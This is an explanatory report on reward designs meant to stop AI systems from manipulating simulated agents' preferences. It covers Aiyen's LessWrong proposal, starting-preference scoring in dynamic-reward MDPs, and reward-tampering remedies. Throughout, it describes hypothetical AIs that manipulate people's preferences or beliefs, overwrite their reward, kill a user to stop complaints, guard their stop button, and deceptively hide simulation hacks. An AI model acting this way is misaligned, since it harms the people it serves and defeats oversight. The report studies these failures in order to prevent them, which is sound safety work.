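# Reward designs that prevent manipulation of simulated agents' preferences

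## What is the proposal, and what is it meant to prevent?

Reward designs against preference manipulation are scoring rules for training an AI system to serve someone else. They are meant to stop the AI from earning a better score by changing what the other party wants instead of supplying what it already wanted. The designs are used in simulation, where the other party is a simulated agent, a program that stands in for a person. The designers know this agent's preferences because they wrote them or can read them. The designs score everything that happens by the preferences the agent had just before the AI began to interact with it. Some of the literature calls this "initial reward"; this report calls it starting-preference scoring.

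The setting is reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by trial and error. The system observes its surroundings and acts, and a scorer (a piece of code, another model or a person) turns the result into a number, the reward. The system's policy is the rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers. Training runs the policy through many episodes and adjusts those numbers to make behaviour that led to high reward more likely. Over time the policy moves towards maximising the expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step. The designers' intentions affect training only through the reward. If the system finds an easier way to get high reward than the one they intended, training reinforces it just as readily.

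### Three things the AI can corrupt

Suppose the simulated agent is a gardener who wants tomatoes growing in a small plot. The AI can dig, water, move objects and talk to the gardener, and its reward is the gardener's satisfaction at the end of the episode. Growing tomatoes is slow, and the AI has quicker ways to make the gardener satisfied.

The AI can make the gardener prefer bare soil, either through persuasion over many conversations or, if the simulation allows it, by altering the settings that encode what the gardener likes. The plot is already bare, so the gardener is delighted. This is preference manipulation, which means changing what an agent wants so that the agent becomes easier to satisfy.

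It can also manipulate the gardener's beliefs and leave the preferences alone. If the gardener checks the plot through a window, hanging a painting of ripe tomatoes behind the glass is enough. The gardener still wants tomatoes and wrongly believes they are there.

The AI can also ignore the gardener and corrupt the record of the reward. The training program keeps the score in the computer's memory, and an AI that finds a way to write to that location can enter any number, even if the plot is empty and the gardener is unhappy.

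Two older terms each cover some of these cases. Reward tampering means raising one's reward by interfering with the process that produces it. The plainest example is overwriting the stored number. On a broad reading, the term also covers interfering with the gardener's mind when the gardener's satisfaction feeds the score, because the mind is then part of that process. Wireheading means producing the signal of success directly, in oneself or in another agent, without the success it stands for. The word comes from the image of an electrode wired into the brain's pleasure centres, but no electrode is necessary. Suppose a simulated Sisyphus, unlike the one in the myth, enjoys rolling his rock up the hill. An AI that counts arrivals at the summit could hold the rock at the top and vibrate it so that it "arrives" thousands of times a minute. This is the same kind of failure, even though nobody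 has touched Sisyphus's brain.

Scoring by starting preferences does not protect equally against all of these shortcuts. It directly addresses the first. If the scorer applies the gardener's original liking for tomatoes to the plot, bare soil scores badly however fond of it the gardener has become. It exposes the painting only if the scorer applies the original preferences to the real plot rather than to the gardener's view through the window. It does not help against an AI that can overwrite the stored number, since the overwriting happens after the judging is done.

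### Aiyen's post

The version discussed here comes from "Alignment and Deep Learning", a 2022 post by a user named Aiyen on LessWrong, an online forum much concerned with AI risk. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Aiyen compared it to the game of go, where programmers never managed to write down explicit rules for what makes a good position. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, avoided the need for such rules with AlphaGo, a neural network that first learned to predict the moves of human masters and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo defeated the Korean champion Lee Se-dol. Aiyen argued that human values are also hard to define explicitly, so perhaps a network could learn them in a similar way.

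Aiyen saw the obvious flaw in the analogy. Go is hard to win but easy to score, whereas human morality is hard to score. Training requires a score, and nobody can write one for "acts in accordance with human values".

The post proposed putting agents with goals of their own into a virtual environment and training them to work out one another's goals. Each agent's training would depend on how well it predicted another agent's goals. The designers would also judge its actions by the other agent's values, so that it could not do damage while learning about that agent. A footnote adds that the scorer should use the "real values of the other agent at the start of the interaction", which Aiyen specified "so as not to reward altering the other agent".

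Aiyen proposed scoring the AI's actions as well as its predictions to prevent a danger that Aiyen considered severe. An AI rewarded only for understanding human values might dissect brains to understand them better. A reader commenting on the post doubted that the second score was enough, arguing that if prediction earns any reward of its own, a powerful system will devote some of its resources to it. It might, for instance, simulate people in every kind of situation, most of them horrible. Aiyen replied that this was why the score also covered how well the AI fulfilled the other agent's values. That helps only to the extent that those values condemn such simulations and the reward for fulfilling them outweighs the reward for prediction. A simpler fix, suggested by the reader's objection, is to drop the reward for prediction. An AI scored only on serving an agent whose goal it cannot see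 still has to learn that goal, but has no reason to study it further than serving the agent requires.

The same reader asked whether the reward would depend on the simulated agent's state, in which case the AI would probably learn to deceive or hack the agent. Aiyen said the design was meant to avoid this. The AI would be rewarded for fulfilling the agent's values, and neither expressed contentment nor silence would count as fulfilment. Aiyen's most extreme example, elsewhere in the thread, was an AI that kills its agent. A dead agent expresses no dissatisfaction, so a scorer that checks only for complaints would record a success. If the AI is scored against the agent's starting preferences, it gains nothing from the killing, provided those stored preferences include the wish to stay alive, or at least wishes that only a living agent can fulfil.

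### The stop button

Aiyen also hoped to prevent failures other than preference manipulation, and much of the post deals with a standard puzzle about shutting an AI down. A robot with a stop button is making tea. If its reward for finishing the tea is higher than its reward for being stopped, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the reward for being stopped is higher, it has a reason to press the button itself, or to behave so badly that somebody else presses it. Adjusting the two rewards only replaces one kind of bad behaviour with the other.

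Aiyen proposed to define the robot's reward by the values of the person who asked for tea. That person would rate all three manoeuvres poorly, because a robot that stops itself has made no tea, one that provokes a shutdown has started a fight, and one that blocks the button has resisted an instruction. The best remaining option is to make the tea and submit if somebody reaches for the button. The problem is closely related to preference manipulation, because provoking a person into pressing a button also means influencing the person instead of doing the task. However, the argument covers only a robot that already has the person's values right. A robot that misunderstood them could conclude that the person would, on the whole, prefer it to resist, and Aiyen relies on training to make that mistake rare.

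Aiyen did not claim that the AI's picture of human values would be perfect. In the post's notation, people have a fixed utility function U, which ranks all outcomes by how much they value them. Designers give the AI some approximation, U′, and problems arise when the AI pushes U′ to an extreme where it no longer matches U. Designers can look for a better U′ or build a system that does not push so hard. A quantilizer takes the second approach by picking at random among the plans that rank in the top few per cent by U′, instead of always taking the highest. Aiyen proposed training on simulated agents mainly as a way to get a better U′, and expected to need something like a quantilizer as well, at least while the AI's model of human values was still rough.

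### Why the training happens in a simulation

Everything above requires the scorer to know what the other agent wants, and we don't have that knowledge for people. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) begins by noting that one could train an assistant directly on a person's utility function if it were given. In practice, the assistant has to infer preferences from behaviour, and people act against their own goals, do not always know them, and change them. This problem doesn't arise in the simulation, because the designers wrote the gardener's liking for tomatoes into the program.

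A simulated agent's utility function can be copied, unlike a person's, so the training program can store a copy where the AI cannot reach it before the AI takes its first step. When the episode ends, the program applies the stored copy to the log of what happened in the simulated world. If the agent is a gardener who preferred tomatoes at the start, the program still scores the outcome by that preference, whatever the AI has done to the gardener in the meantime.

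The other advantage of simulated agents is that there can be many of them. Training with a single gardener would teach the AI to grow tomatoes, but training with thousands of simulated agents with different goals might teach it to find out what an unfamiliar agent wants, which is the skill Aiyen wanted it to learn. A reader compared this to how OpenAI trained a controller for a robot hand in many simulations with varied physical parameters. The controller learned to cope with variation in general and then worked on a real hand.

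Aiyen named XLand, which DeepMind (2021) had presented the year before, as a possible setting. XLand is a 3D game world that generates its own tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes each task as a combination of a world (the terrain, the objects and the starting positions) and a game, which specifies the states that earn each player reward. Training adapts the tasks to the agents' behaviour, and each generation of agents learns partly from the one before and encounters a richer set of other players as training continues. XLand therefore already had two things the proposal calls for, explicit goals for every player and a very large supply of players.

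The proposal would still require changes to XLand. A player in XLand sees its own goal and earns reward for reaching it, while Aiyen's scheme would reward one player according to another's goal and hide that goal from the first player. A player's goal in XLand is also part of the task. If no move in the game can change it, the footnote's rule against rewarding such changes has no effect, and designers would have to add a way to change goals before they could train an AI not to do so or test whether it would. Aiyen remarked that wireheading might be possible during training if the simulated agent were a neural network that the AI could access. Aiyen also thought that seeing an AI hack the simulation could be a useful warning, though a deceptive AI might hold back.

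The plan was then to move from simulated agents to people. After training, the AI would have a general ability to learn values. It would observe and talk to humans, or read what they have written, and adopt human values before anyone let it act on a large scale. One check Aiyen suggested was whether the AI could write out the neural network of the simulated agent it had been studying, but this test has no obvious equivalent for a human brain. The weakest part of the plan is the assumption that a skill learned on programs will carry over to people, whose starting preferences nobody has recorded.

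### An informal idea with some working relatives

The post is a sketch with no formal model or experiment, and Aiyen expected that using the idea would take breakthroughs nobody had yet conceived of. In the discussion, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that a sound scoring rule does not determine what the trained AI will go on to pursue. Another reader later asked whether anyone had implemented the idea and offered to build a first version. No published implementation of the whole design has been found, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since a laboratory could easily build something similar without having read the post.

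Parts of the design already exist, and some are older than the post. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two agents move around a grid and collect objects. One agent, the principal, sees which class of object is the target, and the other, the assistant, has to infer it from how the principal moves or stands still. Both receive +1 for an object of the target class and −1 for any other, so the assistant's reward depends on a goal it cannot see. The researchers ran four experiments with ten training runs each and tested the trained pairs on 100 new tasks. In one result, the pair earned 4.7 points on average, 1.9 of them through the assistant. When movement carried a penalty, the assistant earned more than the principal and by the end of training collected nearly all of the reward, which suggests that it had learned the goal well enough to do the task alone. *Training an Interactive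 Helper* (2019) describes a similar helper, trained to maximise another agent's reward without a reward function or explicit demonstrations for the target task. It adapted quickly and left the other agent better off.

Aiyen wanted training to instil a habit of watching before acting. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (2021), the helper also watches first, compressing each stretch of other agents' unassisted behaviour into a pair of numbers. Agents with the same goal ended up with similar pairs, although no one imposed this grouping. Training the observing and helping parts together from the start gave results that varied a good deal with the random starting point.

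These experiments make it plausible that an AI can learn to serve a hidden goal in a small world, but they don't test starting-preference scoring. In the grid world, the target class stays the same for the whole task, so scoring by the principal's preferences at the start or at the end gives the same number. The two sets of preferences differ only when the AI can change what the principal wants, and then the AI's incentives depend on which set the scorer uses.

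## Why would scoring by starting preferences remove the reason to change them?

Comparing scoring rules takes a model in which the AI's actions can change what a person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built one out of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions open to the AI, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function. Using a single reward function amounts to assuming that the person's wants never change. Carroll and colleagues replaced it with a family of reward functions and let the AI's actions move the person from one to another. Their name for the result is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A,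 P, R⟩:

- S is the set of states of the world, such as a bare plot or a plot full of tomatoes.
- Θ is the set of preferences the person could have. One member of it is θ, and θ_t is the one the person holds at step t.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to preferences θ′, if the AI takes action a in state s while the person holds θ.
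- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person with preferences θ gives to that step.

The transition rule P describes how both the world and the person change. Talking the gardener out of liking tomatoes is therefore an action in this model, just as digging is, and an AI can discover either by trial and error. The reward functions R_θ allow a person to value the same event differently at different times, as the gardener does with a bare plot before and after coming to like bare soil. In the paper, θ includes beliefs and moods as well as tastes, because the methods engineers use to learn a person's reward function can't cleanly separate them. The paper also assumes that every R_θ is known. A simulation can meet this assumption, but it is a strong one for people.

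A standard MDP could include the person's current preferences, θ, in its state. But the easiest reading of that model is that each step is scored by the preferences the person has at that moment, which assumes, without argument, that those are the preferences that should count. A DR-MDP leaves that choice open. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites DR-MDPs as a way to model preference change and AI influence explicitly.

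### Three ways to score the same interaction

Suppose an interaction has a horizon of H steps, numbered 0 to H−1, and r_t(θ) is the reward for what happens at step t, judged by preferences θ. The person has preferences θ₀ before the AI's first action and θ_H after its last.

| Scoring rule | Name in the paper | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | real-time reward | r₀(θ₀) + r₁(θ₁) + … + r_{H−1}(θ_{H−1}) |
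| After-the-fact | final reward | r₀(θ_H) + r₁(θ_H) + … + r_{H−1}(θ_H) |
| Starting-preference | initial reward | r₀(θ₀) + r₁(θ₀) + … + r_{H−1}(θ₀) |

The three totals differ only in the preferences inside the brackets. Real-time scoring uses θ₁, θ₂ and so on, all of which the AI's earlier actions can affect. After-the-fact scoring uses only θ_H, which the AI can influence throughout the interaction. Starting-preference scoring uses only θ₀, which was fixed before the AI acted.

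Training with any of these rules is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that designers who have picked a rule can rewrite a DR-MDP as a standard Markov decision process whose state includes the history so far. Starting-preference scoring needs to store only θ₀ from that history.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example concerns a man called Bob. At each step the AI can either expose him to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing leaves him in his natural frame of mind or returns him to it. Nothing else in the world changes. The appendix gives a full set of rewards for a mathematically identical example, about a personal trainer, and they include the value of doing nothing:

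| | AI exposes Bob | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's reward | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced Bob's reward | +100 | −100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. Under real-time scoring, the first exposure scores −100 because he still hates conspiracy theories. Each later exposure scores 100 because the first one changed his preferences. Exposing him at all H steps therefore totals −100 + 100(H−1), or 100H − 200, compared with 10H for leaving him alone. Starting-preference scoring uses his natural preferences to judge every step, so constant exposure totals −100H, while leaving him alone still totals 10H.

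| Horizon | Real-time: expose | Real-time: do nothing | Starting preferences: expose | Starting preferences: do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | −200 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |

Under real-time scoring, exposing Bob scores higher than doing nothing once the horizon H exceeds 2. Mixed plans do no better, because waiting before the first exposure replaces steps worth 100 with steps worth 10, and letting Bob lapse immediately loses 100. A table in the appendix lists influencing Bob as optimal at every horizon, which contradicts both these calculations and the main text. Under starting-preference scoring, each exposure scores 110 less than doing nothing, whatever happens at the other steps, so it is not worthwhile at any horizon. After-the-fact scoring is the most permissive of the three. It judges every step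 by the converted Bob's preferences, including the step that converted him, so exposure scores 100H and doing nothing scores 10H, and exposure wins even when H is 1.

The protection depends on where Bob starts. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI met him, scoring by his starting preferences would create a form of lock-in, rewarding the AI for showing him conspiracy content at every step and for converting him again if he stopped believing it.

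A defender of real-time scoring could object that natural Bob should rate conversion far below −100 if he dreads it, but a lower rating only raises the number of steps needed for conversion to score higher. If he rates the first exposure −c instead of −100, exposing him scores higher than leaving him alone when −c + 100(H−1) > 10H, or H > (100 + c)/90. With c = 10,000, the AI leaves Bob alone if it has up to 112 steps and converts him if it has 113. Natural Bob could prevent conversion at longer horizons only by strengthening his objection as the horizon grows, and Carroll and colleagues point out that influenced Bob could then raise his enthusiasm in reply, without end.

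They also construct a case in which real-time scoring favours a change that no version of the person wants. In the original state, the person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, the same person rates them at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer to be left alone, but the influenced version rates both options higher. If the AI does nothing for ten steps, it scores 50. If it influences the person for nine steps and stops at the last, it collects 0, then eight rewards of 20, then 25, for a total of 185. The gain comes entirely from the change in ratings. Starting-preference scoring uses the original ratings throughout, so the AI's best plan is to do nothing.

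### What counts as an incentive to influence

In Bob's case it is obvious which action is the influence. In general, almost anything an AI does will affect people a little, and their preferences would drift without it. Carroll and colleagues therefore define influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing, π_noop, which takes an empty action at every step. Under that policy the person's preferences follow some course θ₀, θ₁, … , θ_{H−1}, or one of several possible courses if chance plays a part. This is the natural preference shift. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of those courses:

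Pr(θ₀, … , θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ Pr(θ₀, … , θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

A scoring rule creates an influence incentive if every highest-scoring policy influences the person in this sense. With a horizon of 3 or more, the best policy for Bob under real-time scoring is to expose him at every step, so the incentive exists. Under starting-preference scoring, the only best policy is to do nothing, so there is no influence incentive.

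There is an incentive under this definition only if every best policy influences the person. If one of them leaves the person alone, there is no incentive, even if another manipulates the person and scores exactly as well. Scoring by starting preferences can easily produce such ties. Suppose the gardener has no opinion about being persuaded of things, and the gardener's tastes have no effect on the plot. The AI then scores the same whether or not it talks the gardener into liking bare soil, so it has no reason to do it or to avoid it, and training could produce either behavior. Bob is better protected because his starting preferences count the exposure itself as bad.

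The definition also counts accidental influence. Suppose the designers reward an AI purely for acting at random. The score doesn't depend on the person, but random behaviour may still shift what they want, and if it does, every optimal policy influences them. Researchers who analyse incentives with causal diagrams use a narrower test, under which an incentive exists only if the AI could change its score by setting the person's preferences directly, separately from everything else it does. The randomly acting AI could not, so they would call the shift a side effect. Carroll and colleagues prefer the wider definition because they doubt that side effects are harmless in many real settings.

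It is sometimes unclear what counts as doing nothing. A news feed has to show something, and in their recommender example Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as the inactive option, though they concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) keeps the comparison but allows a different baseline policy, which may depend on culture and on the person's stage of development. It also replaces the yes-or-no test with a budget that limits how far the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy can move from those under the baseline, capping both the total over the interaction and the shift in any single step. This rule would let the AI change people slowly and slightly, which the DR-MDP definition would already count as influence.

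### Long horizons

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that the pattern in Bob's conversion extends beyond the example's chosen numbers, at least in a restricted class of models. These models are finite and deterministic. The person has two possible sets of preferences, old and new. A particular action in a particular reachable state switches them from old to new, and nothing switches them back.

Let g_old be the best average reward per step that the AI can sustain indefinitely without triggering the switch. Let g_new be an average that some policy can sustain after the switch, as scored by the new preferences. By the theorem, if g_new exceeds g_old by more than some positive ε, real-time scoring creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

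The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the switch, triggers it, and then earns g_new per step. Getting to the switch takes a fixed number of steps and may lose a lot of reward, but this happens only once. As the interaction gets longer, the loss per step shrinks towards zero, so the policy's long-run average is g_new. Any policy that avoids the switch averages at most g_old. Over a long enough horizon, the switching policy's total reward exceeds that of any such policy by more than εH. The model is finite, so there are only finitely many policies that avoid the switch, and some horizon is long enough for this to hold against all of them. Beyond it, no policy that avoids influencing the person can be the best, which is what the definition of an influence incentive requires.

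Bob's example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because doing nothing turns him back into his natural self. If his conversion were permanent, g_new would be 100 and g_old would be 10. The AI would gain 90 per step but lose 200 once, because the first exposure brings −100 instead of the +100 that later ones bring. The total gain exceeds the loss at the third step, as the table showed.

The theorem applies only to real-time scoring. Its argument depends on g_new, the average reward as scored by the new preferences, and starting-preference scoring doesn't use the new preferences to assign reward. An AI could still score higher after the switch, but only by bringing about more of what the person originally wanted.

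### Why a short horizon is not enough

If long horizons make manipulation more rewarding, designers might keep real-time scoring and shorten the horizon, which does help in some cases. An AI trained on five-step episodes can't learn a manipulation that takes six steps, and a manipulation that lowers reward at first, like Bob's conversion, may not have time to make up the loss.

Clickbait works the other way round. In the paper's example, a recommender can serve a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher reward at the moment the user clicks, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and later rewards fall. Suppose, for illustration, that a fresh user rates clickbait at 3 and news at 2, while a disillusioned user rates clickbait at 0 and news at 1 and never recovers. A recommender that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, 3 against 2, and changes the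 user in the process. With a horizon of ten, the loss of trust becomes visible in the score. Starting with clickbait and then serving news brings 3 + 9 = 12, whereas news throughout brings 20. The best plan of all, with 21, is nine items of news and a piece of clickbait at the very end, when no later reward is left to lose. (Read literally, the definition of influence misses a change caused by the final action, because its list of preferences stops at θ_{H−1}. For a horizon of 1, the comparison has to include θ_H as well.)

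YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may also let a recommender find new strategies, such as building an addictive habit over many sessions. No horizon is safe in general. In another of the paper's constructions, influencing a person gives a reward of -10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step, while doing nothing gives 1 per step. Influence is the better choice only at horizons from 6 to 15.

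Designers may not know the horizon they have chosen. As of 2016, YouTube's recommender picked one video at a time, which looks like a horizon of 1, but it picked each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching during the session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own recommendations, it converges on the policy a long-horizon learner would find, provided the predictions are accurate and the environment stays stable.

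Starting-preference scoring doesn't stop the AI from serving clickbait either. In the illustrative numbers, the fresh user's ratings apply at every step, so ten pieces of clickbait score 30 and ten of news score 20. The user's own ratings of the clickbait along the way would add up to only 3. The AI gains nothing from disillusioning the user, but does so anyway by supplying what the starting preferences rate most highly. A designer could reply that the fault lies in reading preferences from clicks, and that a properly written simulated user would rate clickbait below news from the start. This is fair, but the protection then depends on how good the starting preferences are.

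### Killing the user

Aiyen's claim that killing the user gains nothing is only partly right. In a DR-MDP, death can be represented as a change of preferences to a θ that gives every event a reward of zero. If a gardener waiting for tomatoes complains once per step, at −1 per complaint, an AI under real-time scoring can stop the losses by killing the gardener. Under starting-preference scoring, the change to the all-zero θ doesn't affect the score, as Aiyen expected.

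Even when the score uses only starting preferences, killing the gardener can raise it, because the death also changes the world. Suppose the gardener's starting preferences mention only tomatoes, at 1 point per healthy plant per step, and the gardener accidentally tramples one of the five plants. The AI gets 4 points a step with the gardener alive and 5 with the gardener dead. Aiyen's claim therefore holds only if the starting preferences include a wish to stay alive that is strong enough to outweigh any benefit from the death. Nearly everyone has such a wish, but a simulated agent has one only if its designers include it.

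The claim also assumes that scoring continues after the user dies. Many simulations end the episode when a character dies. If the remaining steps would each have scored below zero, the AI avoids those losses when the episode ends early. To prevent this, the scorer has to apply θ₀ to all H steps, including those after the user's death.

### The stop button

Aiyen's claim that the tea-making robot would neither press nor guard its stop button depends on the person rating some ways of stopping above others. A reward function can do this as long as the state records how the robot came to stop. For example, a person's starting preferences might rate the outcomes as follows: tea without incident, 10; a robot that stops when told to, 0; a robot that stops itself for no reason, −5; a robot that provokes the person into stopping it, −50; a robot that fights off the order and finishes the tea, −50.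 Under these ratings, making tea is the best option until someone reaches for the button, after which stopping is best.

These numbers assume that the person wants, from the start, the robot to obey later orders. But a stop order often expresses a preference that the person didn't have at the start. For example, they wanted tea, then saw the robot about to step on the cat. If θ₀ covers only tea, the robot scores 10 by resisting and 0 by obeying, so starting-preference scoring trains it to guard the button. Real-time scoring would do better here, because it would judge the robot's resistance by the person's current wish for it to stop. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with a similar conflict. Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order some. An assistant scored by Alice's first request has a reason to ignore the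 second. Aiyen's claim holds for people who want, from the start, to be able to change their minds.

Scoring by starting preferences can still leave a robot with a reason to change them. Suppose the robot scores 10 points for finishing its task and 0 if the person stops it, and there is a 30% chance that the person will press the stop button. Its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it first soothes the person so that they won't want to stop it, its expected score rises to 10. The score still uses only the starting preferences, but the robot gains 3 points because changing what the person wants changes what they do. To remove this incentive, the starting preferences would have to rate the soothing itself at worse than −3.

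### Changes that still pay

Suppose the AI's actions and the states of the world are the same in two interactions, but the person ends up with different preferences in each. Scoring by starting preferences gives both interactions the same total, while real-time and after-the-fact scoring can give them different totals. Under starting-preference scoring, the AI therefore has no direct reason to change the person's preferences. It can still have an indirect reason, because the next state of the world in the transition rule P can depend on the person's preferences, θ. People act on their preferences, so an AI can influence what happens by changing them.

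The paper illustrates this with a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which a human and a robot make soup together. The human enjoys delivering soups, but people in this version come to like whatever task they do, so each onion the human puts in a pot makes onions more appealing and deliveries less so. A robot scored by the human's original taste for deliveries would have a reason to block the human from the pots, even when another onion would raise the team's score. It would do this to manage the human's future preferences, because those affect what the human will do. Nobody has run this thought experiment, but the reasoning is sound.

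Scoring by starting preferences removes the direct gain from changing a person's preferences. An AI trained this way may still change them if the change helps to produce something the starting preferences favour, or as a side effect of producing it. The clickbait user's disillusionment is one such side effect. In another of the paper's examples, the AI helps an ambitious man become the poet he wanted to be, and he then hates the life.

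## How have reward-tampering designs used the same idea?

An AI's own reward function can change too. It is usually a program, and an AI that can edit it can raise its score in much the same way as one that can edit the gardener's tastes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if a rewired reward function gives more reward per step than any genuine achievement, the policy with the highest expected reward rewires whenever it can, whatever it believes about the rest of the world. Rewiring fixes every later reward at the higher value, so no plan that leaves the reward function alone can reach as high a total. An AI that can set its reward to any number easily meets the proof's condition.

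Researchers working on reward tampering have repeatedly arrived at the same remedy as starting-preference scoring, setting the evaluation standard before the AI can affect it.

### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) begins with the example of a chess-playing AI that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A capable enough AI could alter its reward sensor to always report 1 and stop trying to win. Under value reinforcement learning, the AI treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to bring about states of the world that have high utility under that function, rather than maximising the reward it observes.

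This change is not enough by itself. Suppose the AI considers two utility functions possible and can reach two states, a neutral position and a lost game:

| Utility function | AI's initial belief | Neutral position | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The AI could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to read 1. Only u₂ gives a lost game a value of 1, so the reading makes the AI certain that u₂ is correct, and it values the loss at 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both functions, so the AI prefers the rigged loss. It judges the outcome by its final beliefs, which it has manipulated. After-the-fact scoring fails in the same way when the AI manipulates the gardener's final preferences.

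Everitt and Hutter block the move by comparing two of the AI's own predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will show reward r in state s, including the effects of any tampering. C(r | s) is the probability that the state deserves r, which the AI finds by adding up its initial beliefs in all the utility functions that give s the value r. The AI may take an action only if, for every state s the action could lead to and every reward r,

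B(r | s) = C(r | s).

The rigged loss fails this test. The AI is certain that the sensor will read 1, so B(1 | s) is 1, but only u₂ assigns a reward of 1 to a loss, so C(1 | s) is 1/3.

The constraint stops the AI from planning to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction, but still lets it learn. Deciding to open a fridge should not change how likely you think it is to contain milk, although looking inside should. In symbols, the AI's belief in u after seeing r is C(u | s, r) = C(u) C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the readings the AI expects, this becomes

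Σ_r B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = Σ_r C(u) C(r | s, u) = C(u),

because B(r | s) cancels C(r | s). The value of a permitted action a then reduces to

V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

where B(s | a) is the probability that a leads to s. The sensor reading has dropped out. An honest loss is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and the neutral position is worth 0, so the AI tries not to lose.

The initial beliefs C(u) play the same role as θ₀ in starting-preference scoring. If the designers already know the preferences, as they do with a simulated agent, they can put all the probability on one function, and V(a) becomes the expected starting-preference score of the outcome. Value reinforcement learning is more general because it also covers preferences the AI has yet to learn.

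The model cannot represent changing preferences, however, because its utility function is permanent and only the evidence about it can go wrong. If the AI persuades a gardener to like bare soil, the gardener appears in the model as a faulty sensor, and the constraint would forbid the persuasion. But a gardener whose tastes are about to change naturally would also appear as a faulty sensor. If the AI foresaw that change and could not prevent it, every action might fail the test, but the design assumes that at least one always passes.

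The constraint requires less of designers than listing forbidden tricks would. They need a model that predicts states and rewards, and initial beliefs over utility functions that agree with the model whenever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving those beliefs from a few states that the designers are sure are free of tampering. In each of these states, the predicted probability of each reward must equal the total probability that the beliefs assign to the utility functions that would produce it. This gives a set of linear equations to solve.

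They tried this in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions: honest, inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at +3. Two well-chosen honest states were enough to recover the beliefs over ten utility functions. A standard reinforcement learner always went to a state with the sensor stuck at +3, the maximum. The constrained agent chose from its permitted states, which under most settings all had an honest sensor. The designers had listed every state and utility function in advance, and the theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

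The constraint can also allow some tampering. In the neutral chess position, both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies the constraint. The paper also lists a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 as permitted in general, but by the paper's own definition the swap violates the constraint in the lost game, where it would make a reading of 1 twice as likely as C allows. Everitt and Hutter rely on the AI having no reason to tamper and being unlikely to do so by accident.

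A simpler design would skip the constraint and have the AI maximise V(a) directly, using its beliefs at each step. But over several steps, this gives the AI a reason to avoid learning, because its later beliefs will lead it to pursue something other than what it values now.

### Rating the future with the present reward function

The same conflict between present and later goals appears when the AI has a reward function that someone can edit. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. Its reward at each step is

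w_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + w_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the initial settings are w_diamond = 1 and w_rock = −1. Each setting is also a tile on the grid, and the agent flips the setting's sign by standing on the tile. One diamond and two rocks in the goal area earn 1 − 2 = −1 at first, and 1 + 2 = 3 after the agent flips the rock setting. A standard reinforcement learner that plans well will flip it and then push every diamond and rock it can into the goal area.

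In current-reward-function optimisation, the agent predicts what would happen under each plan and rates the predictions with the reward function it has now. Let w_t be the settings at step t, S_k the predicted arrangement of the grid at step k, and m the last step. The agent chooses its action at step t to maximise

R(S_t; w_t) + R(S_{t+1}; w_t) + … + R(S_m; w_t).

Flipping the rock tile changes w_{t+1} but not w_t, so the two rocks still count as −2 in the plan. Everitt and Hutter credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who designed programs that could rewrite any part of themselves, including their goals.

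The agent must be able to apply its reward function to imagined situations, which standard reinforcement learning does not require. A learned prediction of future reward is not a safe substitute, because if the agent wanders over the tiles a few times during training, an accurate predictor will learn that flipping them leads to high reward, and the agent will plan to flip them.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

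Everitt and Hutter check their designs with causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causes, and dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) developed the method to find out which parts of a situation an agent could have an incentive to observe or control.

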